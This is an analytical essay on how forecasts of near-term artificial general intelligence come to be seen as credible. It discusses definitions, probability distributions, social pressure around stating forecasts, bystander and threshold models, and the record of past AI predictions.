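# How near-term AGI forecasts come to be treated as credible

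## What a near-term AGI forecast is, and who judges it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. People who follow the subject call a forecast of when it will arrive a timeline. According to Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, Alan Turing proposed machines with general abilities in 1947, and the term AGI dates from 2002, when the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a book title and a shared name for the work of colleagues who were tired of programs that could do only one thing. Goertzel told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered a "nutcase". In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told major news outlets that it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Better machines explain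 much of this change, and the rest has to do with who makes a forecast and whom listeners are prepared to believe.

### What would have to arrive

AGI forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters don't all have the same event in mind. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in the largest surveys of AI researchers, sets a stricter standard, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effects instead of by comparison with people, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. A system might meet this definition while lacking many human abilities.

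*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists eight such definitions. One scores AI against a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Another requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The study uses the label HLMI both for this standard and for that of an earlier survey, which applied it to machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

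*Pathways to AGI* (2026) breaks the definition of AGI into a series of choices. The machine may have to match people or exceed them; the people may be the best, the average or picked at random; and the tasks may be all, most or some. These choices alone produce eighteen definitions, and they leave open whether the machine must be able to do physical tasks.

The date a forecast gives depends a good deal on which abilities its definition of AGI requires. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, includes robotic abilities in its AGI question. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so this makes the forecast later. But the question doesn't require a system to carry out long projects independently or come up with new scientific ideas, which makes the forecast earlier. Benjamin Todd wrote the review *Shrinking AGI timelines* for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism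 (a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good). He objects that a system could meet the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The predicted date also depends on which stage the forecaster counts as the arrival of AGI. A capability may exist inside one company, then spread into ordinary products, and only later show up in wages or economic growth. Factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before the gains appeared across manufacturing. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the effect, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who sees no major impact on labour until 2045 may both be right. The same people can also give very different answers for different milestones. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters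 (people selected for unusually accurate records, mostly on geopolitical questions) in a 2022 forecasting tournament thought AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or transform the economy as deeply, was much more likely than a year in which world output grew by more than 15%, though some writers would call either one the arrival of advanced AI.

Whether AGI is still in the future now depends on how it is defined. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Brockman put the date at about September 2026, with the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. Toby Walsh, an AI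 scientist at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities.

One response to the disagreement over what AGI means is to give up on the term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it an irrelevant marketing term. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the leading laboratories have fitted their definitions to their own plans, so nobody should treat the differences as measurement error around one true quantity. The choice of definition can also have financial consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems able to earn $100 billion in profit.

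The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the term "AGI" is still useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. It makes sense for hikers in the valley to plan for the cloud and bring ropes, although no one will be able to say exactly when they entered it. The term is most useful from a distance, and he thinks we are already entering the mist. That seems right, and it explains why arguments about the definition have intensified as the machines have improved. But people disagree about more than the definition. Sarma and colleagues find that even when the definition is held fixed, people with similar training in the same organisations reach very different conclusions from the same data.

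### A spread of years

Almost everyone who has thought about when AGI will arrive spreads their forecast over many years. A forecast might give some chance of AGI by 2030, a higher chance by 2040, and leave some probability for the next century or never. People usually quote the median, which is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, but the median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread.

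Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give a median of 2050 for AGI. Ana thinks AGI needs several inventions that will take decades, and she expects them to come. Ben thinks current methods may well be enough, in which case AGI is close. If they aren't, he suspects the problem is very hard.

| | Chance of AGI by 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 50% | 95% |
| Ben | 30% | 50% | 70% |

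Ana and Ben give the same date when asked when AGI will arrive. But Ben thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, fifteen times Ana's 2%, so he has far more reason to pay for precautions that must be ready by then. If AGI has not arrived by 2035, that will not refute his forecast, because he gave that outcome a 70% chance.

Real forecasts look more like Ben's than one might expect. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and he has a reputation for predicting very early dates. Ord reproduces a version of his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In it, 2028 was the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave about a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI that transforms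 the world, is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred.

Ord thinks people disagree about dates partly because they are describing different parts of the same probability curve. "It could happen within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty" are both true on his own forecast, but people worried about the risks say the first, cautious people say the second, and each side thinks the other is contradicting it. Naming a year adds to the confusion, since most readers take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. By the time Kokotajlo and his co-authors were writing, 2027 was an illustrative early case and no longer his median, but many outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, and Ord expects some of the blame to come in 2027. He gives less attention to a drawback of very wide forecasts, which is that they are hard to prove wrong.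 Kokotajlo's is compatible with AGI arriving in either 2027 or 2050, so a listener who wants to know whether he is good at forecasting has to look at something other than the date.

### "Short" and "long"

A short forecast puts AGI within about ten years of the date it is made, and a long forecast puts it later. People have not always used the terms this way. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recalled in her newsletter *Rising Tide* (2025) the debate before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. She wrote that people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should begin at once because it could take as long. People with "long timelines" answered that there was no evidence such AI would come in the next 30 years or so, and that attention should go to bias, surveillance and poor working conditions.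 In 2016, one writer used 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%.

By 2025 many firm believers in long timelines were saying 10 or 20 years, though 20 years was once the outer edge of "short". Ord's example of a long forecaster is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Anyone who reads an old argument about timelines has to work out what "short" and "long" meant when it was written. A person who has held the same date since 2016 may have gone from being seen as an enthusiast to being seen as a sceptic.

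Toner was describing people who follow AI closely. A reader of her post on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that someone had recently asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they laughed and said not in their lifetimes. This is one anonymous anecdote, but it illustrates a point missing from her history, that the range of dates a person can give and be taken seriously depends on who is listening.

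### The Overton window

Such a range is usually called the Overton window, after Joseph Overton, an executive at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he needed to explain to potential donors how a think tank could affect the law without running in elections or voting on bills. Nathan Russell (2006), who wrote the centre's first published account for general readers, asks them to picture an upright yardstick with the most extreme policies on an issue at its two ends and every gradation between. Only one stretch of it is politically possible at any time. A politician who supports a policy outside that stretch risks losing office, however good the policy, so a think tank does better to change what voters will accept than to lobby the politician.

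Overton's favourite example was schooling. In 1980s Michigan, no politician could seriously consider charter schools, but some years later politicians could support them without losing elections. The window's lower edge moved as well, and it became unwise to propose new restrictions on home schooling. Overton died in 2003, and his colleagues named the idea after him. People now apply it well beyond legislation; the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025) mentions magazine writers who have applied it to men's footwear. Overton first used the idea in a pitch to donors, and his work was to shift which policies politicians could support. The evidence for it in these accounts is a handful of stories.

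Overton's idea needs some adjustment for forecasts, because he ranked policies, while a forecast is a claim about the world that comes true or doesn't regardless of what people think of it. The penalty for saying the wrong thing is also different, since a researcher loses the respect of colleagues rather than an election. Here, the Overton window is the range of opinions a person can state in a given community without losing standing, and each community has its own window.

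Whether a forecast is safe to say, whether it is likely, and whether it is well argued are separate questions that are easily confused. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams took the rate at which coal output doubled, turned it into a law of acceleration, extended the law to "Thought", and concluded that progress would be heading straight up by 2025 at the latest. His date fell in the middle of an AI boom, but coal output is still poor evidence about thought. Conversely, a careful model that states every assumption can predict the wrong decade. A claim can also be safe to make with little support. In 2016, for example, a person could dismiss human-level AI in a sentence, while the opposite view took 8,500 words.

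In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky addresses the most common reaction to early dates, which he words as "That's too wild". He tries to turn it into arguments that someone could check, such as that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one, and then answers them one at a time. This is the right approach, because "too wild" is just a remark about the predicted dates until someone says exactly what is improbable.

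A forecast doesn't have to be likely to be worth taking seriously. Todd remarks that if 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, their lack of consensus is no reason to board.

### Who does the judging

Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting AGI, because there has been no earlier AGI to forecast. Todd concludes that there are no experts on when AGI will arrive, only groups of experts with different weaknesses. Each group tends to value the credentials its own members hold.

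Machine-learning researchers look to published research. They understand how the systems work, and a broad sample of them includes many people with no stake in AGI. But working on one family of algorithms gives them little training in judging how fast a whole field moves. Company leaders appeal to what they have seen, and they see the next generation of models before anyone else. Todd credits them with being among the most accurate about recent progress, but he also considers them too optimistic, and they are raising money.

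Professional forecasters want a question precise enough to settle and a forecaster who has been right on similar questions, and they prefer a generalist with a track record to a specialist without one. These track records come from near-term political and economic events, which may be poor practice for forecasting something unprecedented. Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, has engaged more deeply with AI. That partly addresses the worry that forecasters know too little about the subject, but it may also bias the team, since people who choose to study AI tend already to think it matters.

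Effective altruists overlap heavily with the rationalists, a community, much of it online, devoted to reasoning well under uncertainty. Both groups admire forecasters who state probabilities, explain their reasoning and publicly revise their estimates. They give less weight to journal articles, and Sarma and colleagues found that most of the literature on AGI forecasts is in blogs, forums and reports, some of it very influential. Outsiders can find these circles hard to enter. Sun, who set out to understand the believers, traces the whole vocabulary of AI timelines and risk scenarios to about fifty people, mostly around San Francisco, and thinks the word AGI works partly as a password.

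Academic critics question whether technical knowledge is the right credential for judging AGI forecasts. The political scientists Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute rests on questions engineers cannot settle, such as whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. If so, historians, philosophers and economists may be qualified to judge too. The economist Daron Acemoglu refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years out, which is a judgement about forecasting more than about AI. The critics' own methods can also fail. Theodore Modis, a long-standing opponent of runaway-progress forecasts, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle near 72%. In the United States it has passed 90%.

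Journalists mostly judge sources by their titles and independence. When Brockman made his claim about Astra, the reporter at Information Age asked two university academics about it. This is ordinary good practice, but it also presents the question as a dispute between a company and a professor, regardless of how much support each side has. Such reporting also handles definitions poorly. Sun complains of articles that spell out "artificial general intelligence", add a vague definition between dashes and move on.

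Officials usually cannot check the technical case, so they rely on the reputation of the people making it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a warning that AI might cause human extinction, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and many other prominent researchers. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the alarm of scientists and experts when he called for new global measures. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres presented a divided field as a united one. But officials do not always defer to experts. Toner told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy conversations often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the engineers were seriously trying to build it. Officials' judgments also depend heavily on what they think they have been told. In RAND exercises that year, participants' recommendations varied dramatically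 with their definition of AGI and how much warning time they believed they had.

### Opinion in December 2026

Views on when AGI will arrive now range from "already here" to "decades away", and most of the movement has been towards earlier dates. Some company leaders say AGI has arrived, and many academics reply that the term is too poorly defined to support the claim. By Todd's account, the median forecast on Metaculus moved decades earlier after 2020, then slightly later in the year to February 2026. Professional forecasters are no longer reliably more cautious than AI experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected AI to reliably handle day-long software tasks sooner than the AI experts did, and the public expected it much later than either group. Some economists who accept that AGI is near still expect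 it to change the economy slowly. Near-term forecasts are now ordinary among people who work on AI, but much more unusual in many other circles.

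## The social cost of stating an unusual forecast

A predicted date for AGI that sounds ordinary at an AI company can make a person look foolish among physicists or civil servants, so some people keep their forecasts to themselves. People judge a forecast when they hear it, years before events might vindicate it. Even a well-reasoned forecast can leave its author looking wrong. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years should expect a 70% chance of having to explain afterwards why it hasn't arrived, which they could avoid by keeping the forecast private.

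If many people make this calculation, the opinions they state will differ from the ones they hold, and it will be hard to tell by how much.

### AGI talk before 2015

The "nutcase" label that Ben Goertzel remembers from the 1990s had a counterpart in the early 2000s, when talking about AGI "would put you on the lunatic fringe", according to a description quoted in the biographical article *Shane Legg*. Legg was among those talking about it. According to TIME, he came up with the term "AGI" in 2002, independently of the physicist Mark Gubrud, who had used it in 1997, and then popularised it with Goertzel, his former boss.

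The stigma did not stop all work on AGI. Legg wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence" at a Swiss research institute, and in 2010 he, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with the mission of developing AGI. One reason a company took up this goal may be that a start-up can survive on money from a few believers, while a young academic needs the good opinion of a whole field.

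These accounts are weak evidence because they concern people who later did well, and early ridicule makes a better story when success follows it. Researchers who dropped the subject because colleagues laughed are less likely to be asked about it. The mockery was also directed at the ambition to build AGI more than at forecasts of when it would arrive, and a person could want to build AGI and still expect it to take fifty years. AGI was clearly an embarrassing subject, but nobody can tell from these accounts how many researchers privately expected it soon.

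### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay called "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In the essay, he answered people who thought AGI was too distant to prepare for and proposed to start when it came closer. He argued that their plan needs a signal everyone will recognise, and that there won't be one.

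He started from a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When the other two people in the room were actors told to look unconcerned, only 10% did. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real participants. In five of those groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each participant had behaved as students did alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very wide.

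Yudkowsky attributes people's hesitation to leave during a possible fire to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while glancing at the others, who are acting calm for the same reason. Most fire alarms are false, so he thinks visible smoke tells people more about whether there is a fire. But an alarm gets them to leave, because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that leaving is acceptable and won't look silly, and everyone knows that the others know this too. He infers that people misread their own hesitation, believing they are unsure about the fire when they are worried about what the other people in the room will think.

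He then gave several reasons why AGI will have no such alarm. Even inventors misjudge their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Outsiders will do worse, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know. Yudkowsky also thinks researchers who call AGI distant are describing how hard their work feels with this year's tools, and it will always feel hard because they are paid to work on hard problems.

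A milestone won't settle the matter either. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than it had looked, and they could say the same about Go after DeepMind's AlphaGo won.

Yudkowsky's liveliest evidence is a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two kept quiet. From the audience, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another suggested a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence came from a sense of what one ought to say, not from a model of progress. That conclusion is too quick, because a person can be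 unsure which tasks AI will manage within two years and still have grounds for thinking AGI will take decades, much as one can be unsure of next Tuesday's weather and sure that January will be cold. But the silence does suggest that the panellists had rarely had to defend the respectable view that AGI was far off.

The essay also contains a test that readers can run on themselves. You may think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years but feel this is too uncertain to act on. If you would find it much easier to act once everyone else gave the same 50% and agreed on what to do, uncertainty about the date explains little of your hesitation.

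### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research project AI Impacts, agreed with about half of this but thought the part about alarms was wrong, because people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm also rang, and participants surrounded by actors still stayed seated. She suspects that when alarms do clear a building, it is often because they wake sleepers, make an unbearable noise, or have the authority of a school or employer behind them. Those institutions write their evacuation rules before any fire, when caution isn't embarrassing.

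Grace thinks concern more often builds up in conversation. When there may be a fire, for example, someone asks, in a carefully unworried tone, whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and says it might be smoke. A third gets up to look, and someone mentions the dry grass in the next room. The first person to walk out risks their reputation on there being a fire, which makes it a little easier for the next person to follow. She thinks societies handle many risks this way. Worry about the ozone layer began with small groups, some years before the US National Academy of Sciences backed it in 1976. The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA also grew out of the concerns of a few people, whom other scientists opposed until the end.

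An unusual forecast is easier to state when the speaker can point to something concrete. Telling a colleague to look at what GPT-3 can do exposes the speaker's own judgement less than saying that AI seems frightening.

Grace tentatively accepts that fear of looking fearful suppresses caution, but she doubts that the smoke study proves it. The students who stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two guessed that it was a truth gas meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley favoured the view that seeing others stay calm changes how people interpret the smoke. Another explanation, from a psychology textbook by CNM, a community college in New Mexico, is that people unconsciously count on others to deal with the problem. Grace also points out that wearing a cape in public feels much like being the only one to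 react to smoke, so the pressure may be against standing out in general.

Even when the presence of others makes each person less likely to act, someone in the group may still do so. Daniel Stalder re-examined a 1981 meta-analysis of bystander studies and found that when bystanders could communicate little, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person. This doesn't hold for Latané and Darley's groups, which did worse than lone students. But a research field has thousands of members, and only one of them has to state the unpopular date for AGI.

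Nine years after the essay, Grace's description of the process looks more accurate than Yudkowsky's. He expected people to stay in roughly the same state of knowledge until very near the end. Instead, near-term forecasts gradually became respectable among people who work on AI. ChatGPT was one large step, but there was no machine that everyone agreed was AGI. His narrower claim still holds, since no sign has settled the matter, and academics immediately disputed the OpenAI president's 2026 announcement of the AGI era. His warning that embarrassment can feel like uncertainty also still applies, as something for each person to check. But the lack of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act. As Grace says, someone whose best guess was to do nothing should re-examine the evidence and correct for a likely bias towards calm.

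### Who speaks after whom

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) built a mathematical model in which each person has a threshold, the proportion of a group that must join in before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model applies to any choice between two options when the drawbacks of choosing one depend on how many others have chosen it. Stating a forecast of near-term AGI in front of colleagues is arguably such a choice.

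Let r be the share of people who have spoken so far, and F(r) the share whose threshold is at most r. Everyone in that second group now has enough company, so in the next round the share who have spoken becomes F(r). The process stops when another round adds nobody, which is when

r = F(r).

If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other speakers, the person with threshold 0 speaks unprompted. That prompts the person with threshold 1 to speak, and those two prompt the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have spoken, so r = 1.

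If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still speaks, but nobody else will speak after only one other person has, so the process stops at r = 0.01. The group is the same by any ordinary description, and its average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet one person speaks instead of all 100. The silence would also end easily. If a second person spoke for some unrelated reason, both people with threshold 2 would join and the rest would follow.

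Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does. For forecasts, this means that a field's silence about early AGI is poor evidence that its members don't expect it, and a sudden increase in public forecasts of early AGI is poor evidence that they have changed their minds.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a starker case in which every member of a group has a threshold of 1. Each is eager to act once one other person has, but nobody will go first, so they all wait forever. When the simulated people occasionally acted out of turn, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version, the process became much less fragile, because a stray action could fill a gap in the thresholds. Real people also sometimes speak out of turn, so the case of the single speaker is better read as a warning about inference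 than as a prediction that one missing person will keep a whole profession quiet.

Nobody has measured such thresholds for AGI forecasts. Even in other fields, as *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) notes, researchers have used the model mainly for illustration, because practical problems hinder its numerical use. The model also gives everyone's statement equal weight, although a famous scientist's may reassure more people than a student's. And it takes preferences as given, although hearing a well-informed colleague's forecast is a good reason to revise one's own. An outside observer can't distinguish people who have become willing to state a forecast they already held from people who have changed their minds.

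### Pressure on people who doubt

In the model, either opinion can be the risky one to state. In a community that expects AGI soon, a person who thinks it is decades away may wait for others to say so first.

In April 2025, a sceptic predicted on the Effective Altruism Forum that on 1 January 2030 AGI would be neither here nor imminent. Most of the sceptic's reasons were technical or economic, but one was that the people promoting near-term forecasts seemed insular, intolerant of disagreement and closed even to gentle criticism, "a group of people just saying increasingly small numbers to each other". The replies don't fully support this complaint. Several people argued about benchmarks in detail, and one said he was open to betting up to $10,000 against short forecasts. Another called a list of test scores in one of the sceptic's later comments "somewhat disingenuous", which the sceptic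 found needlessly hostile. A sceptic could therefore get a hearing on the forum, but the thread doesn't show who read it and decided to keep quiet.

Earlier signs of the same pressure appear in the comments on Yudkowsky's own essay on LessWrong, a forum central to the rationalist community. One reader asked what evidence there was that AI would far surpass human abilities in a short time, and accused MIRI of simply assuming it. Other readers voted the comment below zero. A member objected that although many of them felt the questioner should know this already, the question was important, the essay had skipped it, and nobody should feel punished for asking. Someone else attributed the downvotes to the sweeping accusation, which may be right, since voters don't give reasons. Another reader, who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, wrote that she felt she owed a reply because her policy was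 to respond whenever someone might see her as the villain.

Grace's explanation is that people mostly care about criticism from their own side. Once a worried minority grows into a group, its members get approval from one another and can ignore laughter from outside, and it becomes awkward within the group to sound too relaxed. When she asked people on Twitter which way they more often felt pushed, most reported wanting to take a precaution and fearing judgement for it, but a decent fraction reported the opposite.

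The evidence for this pressure is about as good as the evidence for the old stigma on AGI, and both consist mostly of complaints and recollections. Yudkowsky's essay arguably adds to the pressure, because if hesitation about AGI is treated as disguised embarrassment, a person who has looked at the evidence and still has doubts has no good way to answer. Sceptics can similarly accuse people of announcing early dates to please their friends. Either accusation may be true of a particular person, but neither has any bearing on when AGI will arrive.

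### The dispute over moderates

*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, started a related argument in 2025 over whether working as a moderate helps or harms a person's judgement. By a moderate he mostly meant someone who works with staff at AI companies, and by a radical someone who campaigns for sweeping policy changes. A moderate has to persuade company staff, who know a great deal about AI and can spot mistakes, whereas a radical mostly addresses officials and the public, who know less and have little time. Shlegeris thought the effect on judgement was "pretty big", and that people who work on radical policy change often seemed sloppy and fond of slogans. He added that this is no strong reason to believe moderates are right.

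Yudkowsky replied that people become moderates by believing things that sound moderate, and that how a claim sounds has no bearing on whether it is true. His examples included Open Philanthropy's work from a few years earlier, which put the median forecast for AGI at around 2050. Another critic argued that the company staff are themselves the problem, because it is hard to keep believing that your friends are doing harm.

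One participant pointed out that moderate beliefs differ from moderate strategies, since a person can hold strange opinions and still act on them cautiously. This removes much of the conflict between Shlegeris, who was asking who checks your reasoning, and Yudkowsky, who was asking what you have to believe to be welcome. Colleagues at the same job could easily catch your technical errors and also wince at an early AGI date.

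The rest of the dispute was about hindsight. Yudkowsky treated the 2050 forecast as plainly foolish. A participant who had thought about these questions before 2020, and found them confusing, answered that people should show something is obvious before the outcome is known. John Wentworth, defending Yudkowsky, compared the forecast to a published proof that mathematicians accept until someone finds a counterexample, when they go back and find the step that was wrong all along. The comparison works only if someone can identify the bad step in the forecast. A forecast can miss because its author reasoned badly or because several uncertain things all went the same way, and you can't tell which from the fact that it once sounded moderate. Yudkowsky had at least attacked the 2050 forecast in writing while it was still respectable, which counts for more than calling it foolish afterwards.

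## Arguments used to dismiss short and long forecasts

A critic can reject a forecast without finding an error in its reasoning. Most of the common dismissals are about forecasters rather than AI. Critics say that earlier experts were wrong, that the forecaster profits from the claim, or that believers sound like members of a church. These can be good reasons to trust a forecaster less, but it is harder to use them to estimate when AGI will arrive.

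### Failed predictions

The oldest argument for dismissing short forecasts is that experts have promised human-level machines since the 1950s and none have come. People who make this argument most often quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

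Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the best-known examples against the original texts. Simon said that machines could do any job by about 1980, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. But people may keep a job that a machine could do because the machine is more useful elsewhere, so the context does more to defend Simon's economic forecast than his technical one. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty for one to beat the champion.

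Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A more extravagant prediction attributed to him may not be genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as expecting that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", which would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes the robot pushing a ramp into place and rolling up it. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

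Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, so nobody can be sure what he expected in 1970. Still, people who use the Life quotation to show that AI experts exaggerate are relying on weak evidence, because the journalist who reported it certainly exaggerated.

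Many people at the time were unconvinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, asked whether he would live long enough to see them settled. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report for RAND, which AI researchers hardly answered. Muehlhauser had expected little from a critic who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger, but after reading the report he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

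People also say that AGI has "always been twenty years away", which is wrong about the years after 1973. Researchers had learned from the early failures, and few discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. The collection is far from complete, but the gap fits the histories he read. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The phrase "AI winter" came from a 1984 panel of AI researchers who worried that other people expected too much.

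### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the argument from past failures helped to cut off funding. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found that most people in and around the field were disappointed by its first 25 years. Respected scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out before believing these.

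Lighthill blamed the failures on what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step of a problem, it has 100 sequences to consider after two steps and ten billion after ten. A computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further. Programs that did well on a table top of coloured blocks would therefore fail in a messier world. Lighthill observed that the successful programs contained a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem.

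His report is much better than a list of embarrassing quotations because it explained why the methods of 1972 would not produce general intelligence. He was right about the dates in his correspondents' letters. But he also wrote that recognising handwriting by machine appeared "completely out of reach", and he was pessimistic about translation programs versatile enough to sell. Ordinary phones now do both. His explanation covered the methods he had seen, and he could not know how long it would take someone to find better ones.

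According to an introduction to the archived Lighthill report, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. These predictions most often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work sound important and too distant to embarrass them during their career.

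Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the forecasts, and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the old ones. Problems have since emerged with both conclusions.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently identified experts using a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. This entry covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, but not experts who argued for their dates. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups, so some "experts" resembled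 the "non-experts" because they were the same people. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation, he found differences between the groups.

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

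The groups are small, and the table doesn't show that AGI researchers know more than anyone else. People who expect AGI soon have a better reason to work on it.

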